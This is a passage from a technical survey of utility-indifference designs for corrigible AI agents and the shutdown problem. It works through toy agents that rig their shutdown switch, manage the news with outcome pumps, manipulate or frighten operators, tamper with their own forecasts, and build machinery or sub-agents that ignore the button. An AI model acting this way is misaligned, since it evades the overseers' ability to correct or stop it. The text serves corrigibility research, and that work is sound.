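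Armstrong proposes a second layer of compensation for changes to the estimator. It cancels only a change's effect on the compensation terms, because a new estimator may be more accurate and the agent should be free to adopt it. The second layer is unnecessary if the estimators are *sequentially unbiased*, meaning that the agent's current estimate always equals the average of what it expects a later estimator to give.

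### Several changes, and several agents

When an objective changes more than once, the compensation constants add up. Suppose the wire agent keeps its wire, and the first switch makes it value staples at 2 points each. Before it uses any wire, a second switch makes it value tacks at 5 points each. The first compensation is 12 − 24 = −12. At the second switch, the agent's expected score goes from 24 points for staples to 60 points for tacks, so the compensation is 24 − 60 = −36. Its final score is 60 − 12 − 36 = 12, the same score it expected when it only wanted clips.

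Armstrong's 2015 paper proves that no permitted change alters the expected value of U, so the agent always expects what it would have got if its first objective had lasted. It is also indifferent between possible new objectives, provided that steering towards one of them neither helps nor harms u. It therefore gains nothing by persuading its programmers to install an objective that is easy to satisfy. In the three-step model, one compensation term for each first action is enough. Soares and colleagues note that with more steps, the agent needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every possible sequence of actions and observations so far.

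Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, gives a version in which the objective may change at every step. The correction at each step is

To make the agent indifferent to the switch, the compensation term equals the future reward the agent would expect under the previous function if it kept pursuing that function, minus the future reward it expects under the new function if it pursues the new one.

The proof works backwards from the last step, where there is no future reward to correct, so the agent maximises its current function. One step earlier, the agent may be about to receive a new function, but the correction will replace the value of pursuing the new function with the value of pursuing the current one. The agent therefore plans as if its current function will last. The same argument applies to each earlier step.

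Compensating each agent only for changes to its own objective can fail when several agents interact. Armstrong describes two self-driving cars that will race on a tropical track but train on a cold one. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely, replace its reward function with zero and compensate it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. The second car discovers that it can win by forcing the first onto an icy patch. The first car has no reason to resist, and soon learns to do the same.

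Armstrong proposes compensating every car whenever any car's reward function changes. Suppose the second car normally has a 40% chance of winning but is certain to win if the first is braked. If the second car forces the first onto the ice, its own expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1, so its correction is −0.6. The first car's expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0, so its correction is +0.6. With these corrections, neither car gains from forcing the other onto the ice. The calculation requires each car to predict what the other would do under each reward function. David Manheim objected in a comment that agents who join later could upset the balance.

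### Changes of policy

The same correction applies when people override an agent's policy and leave its objective alone. *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, a 2017 post by Armstrong, considers a change from reward function R0 and policy π0 to reward function R1 and policy π1. The compensation is

V(R0 | π0) − V(R1 | π1),

where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will collect. *All the indifference designs* (2017) adds that a change of objective can count as a change of policy in which the new policy also selects the reward function.

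This general form explains why Q-learning was safely interruptible without any modification. An interruption leaves the reward function alone, and a Q-learner's estimates ignore the change of policy, so the two values are equal and the compensation is zero. Sarsa does need compensation. Suppose it arrives in state s′, where its own policy would take action a but an interruption forces action a′. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the correction as

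α · γ · [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves an estimate. Adding this amount has the same effect as Orseau and Armstrong's repair.

### Three goals that indifference can serve

Several of these designs do more than one thing at once, and Armstrong and O'Rourke separate three goals:

- **Event-dependent rewards.** The agent's reward depends on an event, but the agent has no reason to manipulate the event's probability.
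- **Effective disbelief.** The agent behaves as if an event will never happen.
- **Seamless transition.** The agent pursues one reward fully until a certain time and another afterwards, and is indifferent to the change beforehand.

Compensation terms serve the third goal. An agent rewarded by R up to the change and by R′ after it would ignore any R that its early actions could produce after the change, and it would sacrifice some R beforehand to prepare for R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead have the agent maximise R′ after the change plus a correction, equal to the most R it could still have expected at that point minus the R′ it does expect. When the agent plans before the change, the expected R′ cancels, leaving only the R it could have gone on to earn. Their Theorem 17 states that the agent's actions before the change are optimal for R, assuming its later actions would be too, and that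 its actions after the change are optimal for R′.

One of their examples shows how the goals differ. A robot at an event hands out wristbands meant for attendees old enough to drink, then serves drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. A person checks one attendee in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts a point from the robot for it. If the robot simply adds up these rewards, it should give everyone a wristband. An attendee who looks too young has a two-in-three chance of being too young, so the expected penalty for giving them a wristband is only 1/150 of a point, while serving them a drink earns almost a full point.

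Each goal has a different remedy. With an event-dependent reward, the robot's score for drinks depends on the attendee's real age when a person checks it, and the robot can't influence that. With effective disbelief, the robot ignores every world in which nobody checks, so it acts as if a check is certain. With a seamless transition, the robot cares only about avoiding fines while it gives out wristbands, and about drinks afterwards. A correction cancels the drink rewards it expects. All three robots give wristbands only to people they think are old enough.

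The wire agent in the three-step model combines a seamless transition with effective disbelief. Its goal changes smoothly from clips to staples, but before the switch it plans only for the worlds in which it keeps wanting clips. An event-dependent reward doesn't require that disbelief. If the switch were a random event beyond the agent's influence, the agent could count clips in some worlds and staples in others, and save wire for both.

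## How the agent imagines the switch not happening, and the bets that follow

A compensated agent ranks its actions by how much u it expects if the switch doesn't happen. This leaves open which worlds count as ones without the switch. They could be the worlds in which nobody pressed the button, those in which someone pressed it but the signal failed, or those in which an outside force held the button up whatever people did. The compensation formula looks similar in each case, but the resulting agents behave differently, and each definition has a flaw.

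### Worlds in which nobody pressed the button

The three-step model uses ordinary conditioning. For each first action, the agent discards every world in which the switch happens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. It then maximises E[u | no switch; a₁].

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show what goes wrong. The objective u gives 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, the button's state is unrelated to the coin, so the action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the action is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't change the coin's odds.

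The agent acts as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent tails. This is *managing the news*, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis coined to criticise evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out. Under the theorem, the agent won't give up any u to alter the probability of the switch, but u is measured only in the worlds without the switch. By that measure, the arm gives up nothing and gains 5 points.

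The less likely the good outcome is, the larger the effect. Suppose the agent buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Given that nothing presses the button, the ticket has won, so the agent plans as if winning were certain. Arbital calls a button used this way an "outcome pump" or "improbability drive".

The wire agent can do the same if it has a chance of getting more wire. Suppose a courier has a 1-in-10 chance of bringing another 12 units before midnight. Keeping the wire is now worth 12 + 0.1 × 12 = 13.2 clips. The agent also has a fifth option, *rig*, which spends 1 unit of wire on a device that sets off the switch unless the courier has come. If the courier does come, the switch keeps its usual 0.5 chance. After rigging, the agent has 11 + 12 = 23 units in every world without the switch, so it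 chooses to rig. This raises the chance of the switch from 0.5 to 0.95 without making the courier any more likely to arrive.

An agent that can't reach its own button can only influence the people who press it. Soares and colleagues point out that it might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events disappoint it, so that the programmers press the button in exactly those cases. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), which reproduces online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this failure as an incentive to terrify the user after every setback. The agent also has a reason to change the programmers if they tend to shut it down after it receives what it considers good news.

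### Compensation based on the situation at the press

In the coin example, the agent gets too much compensation because the amount depends only on the first action. After tails, it is compensated as though the coin had landed heads. One remedy is to base the compensation on what the agent knows at the time of the press. After tails, the agent would then receive what tails was worth under u, which is 0. The arm would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

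A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* arrived at this idea independently, then withdrew a post about it after learning how close it was to Armstrong's work. In the commenter's example, Bob is crossing London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When she presses it, a device works out how long each journey would take from where Bob is and adjusts his pay to keep his expected reward the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. A traffic jam costs him the same whether or not Alice then presses the button, so he gains nothing by having her press it after a jam. The designer can replace the device by writing the whole calculation into Bob's reward beforehand as a long list of cases.

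The commenter thought this fully solved the narrow problem of swapping two objectives without giving the agent a reason to control the button, and wondered why the book treats it as open. The remedy stops Bob from managing the news, but it relies on the agent knowing the relevant facts when the button is pressed, and it doesn't make the agent's bets sensible.

The first weakness came up in 2016 in the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*. Armstrong had answered a worry about managing the news with the same remedy: if the agent holds n units of resources when the button is pressed, the compensation should assume n units. A commenter replied with a case in which the agent never learns n. The agent builds a sub-agent and then sleeps through everything else. The sub-agent receives between 1 and 10 units, each number equally likely, and can turn each unit into one paperclip.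 It can also press a button that changes the sleeping agent's objective to staples, and it can make 42 staples without using any units.

If the sub-agent never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. Suppose the agent instead designs the sub-agent to press the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer. When the sub-agent doesn't press, it has between 6 and 10 units and makes 8 paperclips on average. When it does press, the sleeping agent scores 42 for the staples, plus 8 in compensation for the lost paperclips, minus 42 for the expected staples. The agent therefore scores 8 either way and prefers this design to one that never presses the button.

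Armstrong blamed a loose definition. The compensation should come from worlds in which someone pressed the button and the change of objective failed, not from worlds in which nobody pressed it. When the change fails, the sub-agent has between 1 and 5 units and makes 3 paperclips on average, so the scheme is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and the agent no longer gains from it.

### A rare event that blocks the signal

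This definition requires a small chance of failure after every press, which is why Armstrong's 2010 report tied the switch to a physically random event. Another commenter in the same exchange restated the design as a coin toss. After a press, someone tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a billion, and the agent's objective changes only if the coin lands tails. The agent chooses its policy assuming the coin will land heads.

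The formula confirms this description. Say that a press sends a signal and that a random event very occasionally blocks it. The agent scores a world by u if there is no signal or if the event blocks the signal. If the signal gets through, it scores the world by

v − E[v | sent, gets through; a] + E[u | sent, blocked; a].

Averaged over the worlds in which the signal gets through, the two v terms cancel and leave E[u | sent, blocked; a]. The worlds in which the event blocks the signal already have that average. The expected utility of an action a is therefore

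P(not sent; a) · E[u | not sent; a] + P(sent; a) · E[u | sent, blocked; a].

A plain u-maximiser would compute the same total if it replaced the true distribution with this one, for every world w:

q(w; a) = P(not sent; a) · P(w | not sent; a) + P(sent; a) · P(w | sent, blocked; a).

The distribution q assigns zero probability to worlds in which a signal gets through. To compensate, it scales up the small probability of worlds in which the event blocks a signal. The probability that someone presses the button stays accurate, and only the probability that pressing it works is wrong.

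This stops the lottery trick as long as the random event is independent of everything else. With the device in place, the agent sends no signal if the ticket wins, which has a one in a million chance of happening. Otherwise it sends a signal, which is blocked under q, but blocking the signal doesn't change whether the ticket wins, so the ticket keeps its true chance of winning. The wire agent values rigging the switch at 11 + 0.1 × 12 = 12.2, less than the 13.2 it assigns to keeping the wire.

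The protection disappears if the agent can influence the random event. It could then make sure it presses the button and arrange for the signal to get through unless the ticket wins. The only worlds that count would be those where the event blocks the signal, and the ticket wins in all of them.

The agent makes terrible bets even when the random event is one it can't influence. Suppose the event blocks one signal in 10¹⁰⁰. The wire agent, which has 12 units of wire, offers a businessperson a bet. The agent will press its own button, and if the signal gets through, it will hand over all its remaining wire. If the event blocks the signal, the businessperson will hand over ten times as much. The businessperson accepts because they are almost certain to win. Pressing the button uses 1 unit, which leaves the agent 11 to stake. Under q, the signal is certain to be blocked, so the agent expects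 to keep its 11 units and collect 110 more. It values the bet at 121 clips, compared with 12 for keeping its wire, so it makes the bet and almost certainly loses everything.

The agent judges the odds correctly and expects to lose the wire, but it also expects compensation at the switch equal to what it would have had if the event had blocked the signal. A simpler bet has the same structure. If someone offers the wire agent 1 unit if its objective stays the same, against all 12 of its units if the objective changes, the agent values the bet at 13 clips and accepts. One participant in the exchange under *Double indifference is better indifference* wrote that such an agent will take bets at any odds against ever becoming a v-maximiser. Basing the compensation on the situation at the press, as in Bob's case, doesn't help, because the unsettled bet is part of the situation at that moment. Soares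 and colleagues also note that Armstrong's version still leads agents to take bad gambles.

### Treating the switch as having a fixed probability

A different approach stops the agent from gaining by altering the probability of the switch by fixing that probability in the formula. In Arbital's example, the agent maximises

0.75 · E[u | a, no press] + 0.25 · E[v | a, press],

whatever the true chance of a press. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which u has a weight of 1.

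Fixing the weights does remove one motive for interference. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which is a disaster under u but matters little under v, an objective that only covers shutting down. An agent with an uncompensated switch-conditional utility would want to press the button so that the outcome would be evaluated under v. With fixed weights, u always counts for three quarters of the total, so the agent gains nothing just by making a press more likely.

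But the agent can still choose which worlds contain a press. It takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits, so the asteroid misses in every world without a press. The agent therefore acts as if it had cut the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%, even though the asteroid is still on course. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

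This fault can occur even when both objectives are equally easy to satisfy. In another example from the 2016 comments, an agent receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, sees how many it has, and may press a button that changes its objective from paperclips to staples. Each unit makes one of either product, and the formula gives each objective a weight of one half. The highest-scoring policy is to press only after receiving 10 units. The agent then makes an average of 5 paperclips when it doesn't press and 10 staples when it does, so the policy scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5. No policy can actually make more than 5.5 objects on average. The score is higher because the formula treats the agent as if it received 10 units half the time instead of one time in ten.

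The wire agent with equal weights also rigs the switch. It has 23 units if the switch doesn't happen and about 11.6 if it does, because the courier has come in only one of the nineteen cases where the switch happens. The average is 17.3, against 13.2 for keeping the wire. The weight of 0.5 matched the true chance of the switch until the agent interfered. Arbital also warns that treating one probability as fixed while the agent updates the others normally could disrupt its learning and make its later plans conflict with its earlier ones.

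### Choosing an action that matches its own forecast

The researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule under which the fixed probability has to be correct. The agent looks for an action a₀ that is best when the weights are the chances of a press that a₀ itself produces. That is, a₀ must be among the actions a that maximise

P(no press | a₀) · E[u | a, no press] + P(press | a₀) · E[v | a, press].

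They call such an action *stable*. Arbital first examines a version with ordinary conditioning, which may have no stable action. In the asteroid example, suppose both objectives count a hit as equally bad. If the chance of a press starts at 10%, the agent does best to press if and only if the asteroid hits, since this seems to cut the chance of a hit to 10%. But that policy makes a press 99% likely. With the chance of a press fixed at 99%, the agent does better to press only if the asteroid misses, which seems to cut the chance of a hit to 1%. That policy makes a press 1% likely, so the agent goes back to pressing if the asteroid hits.

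The wire agent has the same difficulty choosing between keeping and rigging, because the chance of a switch under each action makes the other action score higher. Keeping gives the switch a 0.5 chance, and at that weight rigging scores 17.3 and keeping scores 13.2. Rigging gives it a 0.95 chance, and at that weight rigging scores 0.05 × 23 + 0.95 × 11.6, or about 12.2, which is less than the 13.2 for keeping.

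Olah and Taylor's proposal replaces conditioning with the *do* operator, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Conditioning on an unpressed button means learning that the button is up and drawing conclusions about why. do(no press) means setting the button to "up" from outside and cutting its links to its usual causes, so its position is no evidence about them. In the coin example, the coin still has an even chance of landing tails after do(no press), whether or not the arm exists. Building the arm and watching are both worth 5, so the agent gains nothing by building it.

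The drawback of cutting those links is that the agent takes seriously worlds that could hardly exist. If an operator pushes the button, the agent evaluates u in a world where the operator pushes and the button doesn't move. Arbital suggests that such an agent might give the actual world zero or near-zero probability, since it ignores the real connection between the button and everything else.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) works out the consequences by simulating the intervention with a three-sided die:

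- With a tiny probability ε, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down.
- With the same probability ε, a hidden mechanism pushes the button down.
- Otherwise neither mechanism acts, and the button responds to force as usual.

The agent sees the button but not the die. It scores worlds of the first kind by w · u and those of the second kind by (1 − w) · v, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Worlds of the third kind, which make up nearly all the probability, score nothing. The agent therefore maximises roughly

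ε · (w · E[u | do(no press)] + (1 − w) · E[v | do(press)]).

Setting w close to 1 gives a variant of compensation, and setting the weights to match the true chance of a press gives the causal form of the stable-action rule. The agent counts only worlds where pushing or guarding the button has no effect, so it has no reason to do either.

The first problem is again that the agent takes bad bets, because it acts as if the button's movement had nothing to do with anyone pushing it. Suppose w is one half and someone offers the wire agent a bet that wins 2 units if the button stays up the next time an operator pushes it, and loses 1 unit if the button goes down. By the agent's weights, the bet gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units on average, but the agent would lose 1 unit almost every time because the button almost always goes down when pushed.

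The second problem, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is that if the operators push the button and it doesn't go down, they will try to stop the agent in some other way, perhaps with bombs. Such a failure almost never happens, but it happens in exactly the worlds where the agent cares about u. The agent therefore has a reason to make sure beforehand that people won't use bombs, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. The operators could promise not to react to a broken button, but the post describes this as brittle and unrealistic. An agent that assumes a random event will block the signal has the same motive, because it too plans for the worlds where a press fails.

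Some people still look to interventions for a solution. Another commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* points to a shutdown proposal by the researcher John Wentworth, who argues that it avoids managing the news because it uses *do* operations instead of conditional probabilities. That resolves the coin-and-arm example, but a proposal of this kind also has to solve the problems with the bets and the bombs.

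### Tampering with the forecast

All these rules take the agent's forecasts as given, but an agent that calculates its own compensation can gain by distorting them. Armstrong's second layer of compensation, *double indifference*, is meant to prevent this. In *Example of double indifference* (2017), u is 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, v is the reverse, and the agent's objective will change from u to v before the toss. Until then, the agent can replace the module that calculates its expectations.

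With an accurate module, the compensation is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the agent expects a score of 0.5. Suppose it could install a module that puts the chance of heads at 90%. At the switch, that module would calculate the compensation as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Using its current, accurate module, the agent expects 0.5 from the toss plus 0.8 in compensation, a total of 1.3, so it installs the inaccurate module.

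The second layer corrects for this when the agent changes modules. It subtracts the 0.8 in compensation that the agent now expects the new module to award, and adds the 0 that the present module would have awarded. The expected score returns to 0.5.

If the agent's module changes only by learning from genuine evidence about the coin, its estimators are sequentially unbiased and it doesn't need the second layer. Suppose the new module will put the chance of heads at 90% or 10%, depending on evidence it hasn't yet seen, and the agent considers the two results equally likely. The compensation will be 0.8 or −0.8, so its expected value is zero.

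The second layer needs the total of all future compensation to have a finite expected value. Armstrong's *Double Corrigibility* (2016) notes that guaranteeing this would require bounded utility functions and a discount rate, but the total is often finite without them. The intermediate terms cancel however many times the objective changes, so the expected total is what the agent would have achieved under its first objective minus what it expects to achieve under its last.

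Double indifference protects the agent's estimates from its own tampering but doesn't change which worlds the agent plans for. An agent with both layers of indifference still acts as if its objective will last and still accepts the businessperson's deal.

### Influence over the switch and mistaken probabilities

The wire agent with a courier on the way shows that these designs have two separate faults: interfering with the switch, and acting on a wrong probability that the objective will change. The last column of the table gives the probability the agent uses when it bets on that change.

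| How the agent treats the switch | Keep | Rig | Choice | Chance of a change, for betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning | 13.2 | 23 | Rig | 0 |
| Compensation based on the situation at the press | 13.2 | 12.2 | Keep | 0 |
| A rare event blocks the signal | 13.2 | 12.2 | Keep | 0 |
| Fixed weights of 0.5, with conditioning | 13.2 | 17.3 | Rig | 0.5 |
| Stable action, with conditioning | 13.2 | 17.3 or 12.2, depending on the weight | Neither is stable | none settled |
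| Fixed weights of 0.5, with intervention | 13.2 | 12.2 | Keep | 0.5 |

The agent rigs the switch when it treats the state of the switch as evidence about the courier. Breaking that link is enough to stop the rigging. Soares and colleagues suggested doing this by replacing conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead uses reward predictions that assume the agent has prevented an update at no cost.

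The wrong probabilities are harder to remove. A designer may want them for some purposes, and Armstrong and O'Rourke treat effective disbelief as a goal in its own right. But wrong probabilities can bring back the first fault. The wire agent had no reason to press its button until the businessperson arrived. Pressing it then let the agent bet on an event that it treated as certain and everyone else considered impossible.

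*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy two conditions, so a designer can't expect to repair both faults while keeping the agent coherent. The first condition, *sane pure bets*, restricts the agent's choices between actions that leave shutdown equally likely. The second, *weak indifference*, is necessary but not sufficient for robust indifference to shutdown.

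An agent can't consistently prefer to have more wire after the switch and also be indifferent to the chance of the switch, whatever is at stake. Suppose the switch has a 0.5 chance, and the agent would rather have 12 units left after it than none. If the agent is indifferent to the chance of the switch, each of these prospects must be worth the same to it at a chance of 0.5 as at a chance of 0. But at a chance of 0, the amount of wire left after the switch can't matter, so it can't matter at 0.5 either. A fully indifferent agent will therefore bet all the wire it would have after the switch to get more if the switch doesn't happen.

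## Whether the agent preserves the switch in itself and its successors

After the switch, an agent needs not only raw materials but also working tools, machines that obey it, and the part of its own code that responds to the button. Compensation gives it no reason to look after the last three.

Soares and colleagues describe an agent starting a construction project that has to write the software for its heavy machinery. The software can either bring the machinery to a safe halt when someone presses the shutdown button or ignore the button. If ignoring the button saves even a little time or computing power, the agent writes the software that ignores it. Adding a severe punishment to v for machinery that keeps running after a press does not change the agent's choice.

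Theorem 6 states the general result. Take two first actions, a and b, where a is better for u and b is better for v:

ε = E[u | no switch; a] − E[u | no switch; b] > 0

δ = E[v | switch; b] − E[v | switch; a] > 0

The compensated agent prefers a, however small ε is and however large δ is. By Theorem 4, the agent values each first action at the u it expects if the switch doesn't happen. By that measure a is better by ε, and the comparison doesn't involve δ.

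If the agent chooses a over b and the switch happens, it loses δ points of v. The compensation term offsets this loss because its penalty part shrinks by the same δ, and its bonus part grows by ε. The agent therefore gains ε overall, even in the worlds where someone presses the button and the machinery keeps running.

The wire agent faces this choice if it can also start with *convert*, which turns all the wire into a machine that yields 13 clips but can never make staples. The chance of the switch is still 0.5, and each staple is worth 1 point.

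| First action | Clips without the switch | Staples with the switch | Compensation | Score with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 12 | 12 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| Convert | 13 | 0 | 13 − 0 = 13 | 0 + 13 = 13 |

The agent converts because converting is worth 13 and keeping the wire is worth 12 in both cases. Converting loses all 12 staples for the coming objective, and the compensation rises from 0 to 13 to cover the loss. The agent would make the same choice if the switch were 99% likely. Without compensation, the switch-conditional agent would value converting at only 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 and would keep the wire.

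### A compensation term that changes over time

Arbital reports a related argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein against Armstrong's original proposal. In that proposal, the compensation term, θ, is the most u the agent could expect minus the most v it could expect. θ changes as the agent's prospects change, so the designer must decide which value of θ the agent uses when it thinks about its future.

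If the agent uses today's value of θ, it will disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different one. Suppose the wire agent has a very small chance of finding a tool this evening that makes two clips, but still only one staple, from each unit of wire. This morning θ is close to 12 − 12 = 0. If the agent finds the tool, θ will be 24 − 12 = 12, and the evening agent will leave the switch alone. But with θ at 0, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 12 = 18 and jamming it would be worth 22, so the morning agent has a reason to rewrite itself to jam the switch if it finds the tool. If it freezes θ at 0, it is back to a fixed payoff that goes out of date.

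The designer can instead have the agent use whatever value θ will have by then, so that it no longer disagrees with its later selves. But the agent then foresees that anything that harms its prospects under v will raise θ by the same amount, so it acts as though u were its whole utility function. If it can rewrite its own code, it has no reason to keep its shutdown function. The term in the three-step model has this second fault because it depends on the agent's first action.

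### What the agent should pay to keep the switch

A better formula for the term can't remove the conflict if the agent must behave exactly like a u-maximiser before the switch. A true u-maximiser would write the software that ignores the button, so an agent that imitates it exactly must do the same. The fifth desideratum requires that imitation and the fourth requires successors that obey the button, so an agent can't satisfy both when obedience reduces u.

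Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour. They reject "at all costs" because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked. To stop the wire agent from converting, a designer has to make it give up 1 clip to save 12 staples. The loss is small, but the agent needs some rate for comparing clips with staples before the switch, just as it would if it gave v some weight in advance. Compensation had seemed to make such a rate unnecessary.

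*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes access to the switch a separate part of the agent's utility and ranks it strictly above task reward, so no amount of task reward can make up for losing access.

### Armstrong's own version

Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version of compensation avoids this failure, but they don't explain how. They cite a paper by Armstrong that was then forthcoming. The published paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, doesn't support their claim.

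In that paper, Armstrong considers an agent that maximises u, will soon maximise v, and can act now to raise or lower v without affecting u. He proves in a lemma that the agent is indifferent between these actions, because its compensation deducts the v it expects and so cancels any change in v. An agent that gives no weight to losing v will accept that loss for any gain in u, which is the failure in Theorem 6. The wire agent in this version plans for the rare event that blocks the signal. In that event it would have 13 clips if it converted the wire and 12 if it kept it, so it converts the wire.

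Armstrong also says that the agent may dismantle the button if it needs raw materials. According to a note, the agent might have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might build subagents without that machinery. Armstrong suggests that a small change to the framework might solve these problems, but doesn't describe one.

### A reward function that the world can alter

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, by Koen Holtman, says that its design meets all five desiderata. The paper places the agent's reward function inside the modelled world, where the agent or an outside force can change it. The agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, so it judges the future by its current reward function.

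The paper's toy universe is a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car earns 1. After people press a button, each new petrol car loses 2 points instead. They press it after the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them to press it earlier or later, which reduces that step's output by one car. An agent without compensation lobbies for a delay whenever it has any lobbying power, and with enough power it prevents the press for the whole run.

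The remedy is a correction that the agent receives at the press:

V_u(x) − V_v(x)

Here x is the situation at the press. V_u(x) is the reward, as measured by u, that an agent maximising u would earn from then on, and V_v(x) is the same for v. With this correction, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones, at every level of lobbying power tested.

The simulator also ran a version of the three-step compensation term, which failed. The agent could foresee with certainty that the button would be pressed at the next step, so the value of "no press" was undefined. The simulator set that value to zero, and the agent lobbied. In a test based on the coin and the button-pressing arm, an agent with the three-step term gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. With the new correction, it gambled only when its chance was at least 50%.

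The new correction also gives the agent a reason to protect its coming objective. V_v(x) describes an agent whose v is intact, whatever the real agent has done to itself. If the agent has altered v to some other function, v′, its prospects at the press are worth

(the v that an agent maximising v′ would earn) + V_u(x) − V_v(x).

If the agent leaves v alone, the first and last terms cancel, and V_u(x) remains. If v′ leads to worse choices as judged by v, the first term is smaller and the total falls below V_u(x). Such a change therefore lowers the agent's expected score if there is any chance of a press. In the factory, the agent could change the score for petrol cars after the press. It was indifferent to a new score of 0.5, because electric cars would still earn more, but it refused scores of 1 or above.

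Suppose someone offers the wire agent extra clips if it edits its future objective to make it produce tacks after the switch, which v doesn't count. Under the three-step formula, the compensation covers the 12 lost staples, so a single clip persuades the agent. Under the new correction, the agent loses 12 points if the switch happens, or 6 on average, so it refuses any offer below 6 clips.

### Equipment and sub-agents

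The correction doesn't protect the equipment that v will need. An intact v-maximiser with the same broken machines would do no better than the real agent, so V_v(x) falls along with the agent's prospects. The wire agent still converts, because a v-maximiser that inherited the clip machine would make no staples either. In the factory, the machinery for electric cars will break at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to save it. The agent with the correction doesn't save the machinery, and stands idle once it breaks.

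*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* adds a sixth desideratum to cover this case: the agent should maintain the equipment it needs for minimally successful shutdown behaviour. The designer achieves this by adding to u a penalty of 10,000 points for any step at which a v-maximiser in the agent's position could expect less than 5 points. The agent then saves the equipment. The penalty also counts inside V_u(x), so the agent can't escape it by changing when the button is pressed.

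The penalty is one way to set how much the agent should give up to keep its capacity. The agent will give up a great deal to keep a minimum capacity, but nothing to keep more than that. If the wire agent could convert part of its wire, a threshold of 5 staples would protect 5 units and leave the other 7 unprotected.

Successors raise the same problem. The factory agent can build a second petrol line and put a sub-agent in charge of it. For the same resources, it can build a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that doesn't. With the correction alone, the agent is indifferent between them. With the penalty, it builds the one that obeys. But neither version gives the agent a reason to make a sub-agent stoppable if that sub-agent produces only petrol engines, because the factory's v counts only finished cars. The paper predicts that in such cases a capable agent in an uncertain world will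 want to be able to stop and redirect its sub-agents anyway. This is reasonable, but the paper doesn't prove it.

The paper also proposes a button that is hard to disable. The agent may pursue u only while it keeps receiving signed permission messages, so people can "press" the button by stopping the messages. To defeat the system, the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key.

### Hostile universes

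The proofs assume that at least one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function intact. The paper uses two imaginary animals to show what happens when this assumption fails. No agent can stop the Unstoppable Weasel from getting into its computing core and chewing the wiring. The Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes its correction term. In the simulation, the agent turned down 4 cars but accepted 6, and its successor then lobbied to delay the button press.

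A further penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars. If the penalty is too large, the agent might put most of its resources into guarding its core against meteorites, and an attacker could extort cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function.

The first proof also assumes that the outside world behaves the same way whichever reward function the core contains. Without this assumption, the agent benefits from building a device that sabotages electric-car production if it detects a pure v-maximiser. The real agent never triggers the device, because its function combines u and v. But V_v(x) describes a pure v-maximiser, so the device lowers V_v(x) and raises the correction. The agent builds the device and then lobbies to bring the press forward. The paper solves this with a revised correction in which the imagined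 agents carry the same combined function as the real one, so the device can't distinguish between them.

### Repeated updates

People may need to correct an agent more than once. In an example from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an agent exploits a loophole in its definition of happiness, and its owners upload a new reward function that counts smiling people only if they aren't on smile-inducing drugs. The agent may then find another loophole.

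*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the design to any number of updates. The agent has a permanent *container* reward function, which refers to a *payload* function that people can replace through an input terminal. When the payload changes from p to i, the container adds V_p(x) − V_i(x) to the reward from i.

Holtman proves that the agent always does what a maximiser of its current payload would do if the payload could never change. The proof works backwards from the last step, like the proof for Armstrong's step-by-step correction. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals, provided the copy of the signal inside its core affects the rest of the world only through the agent's own actions.

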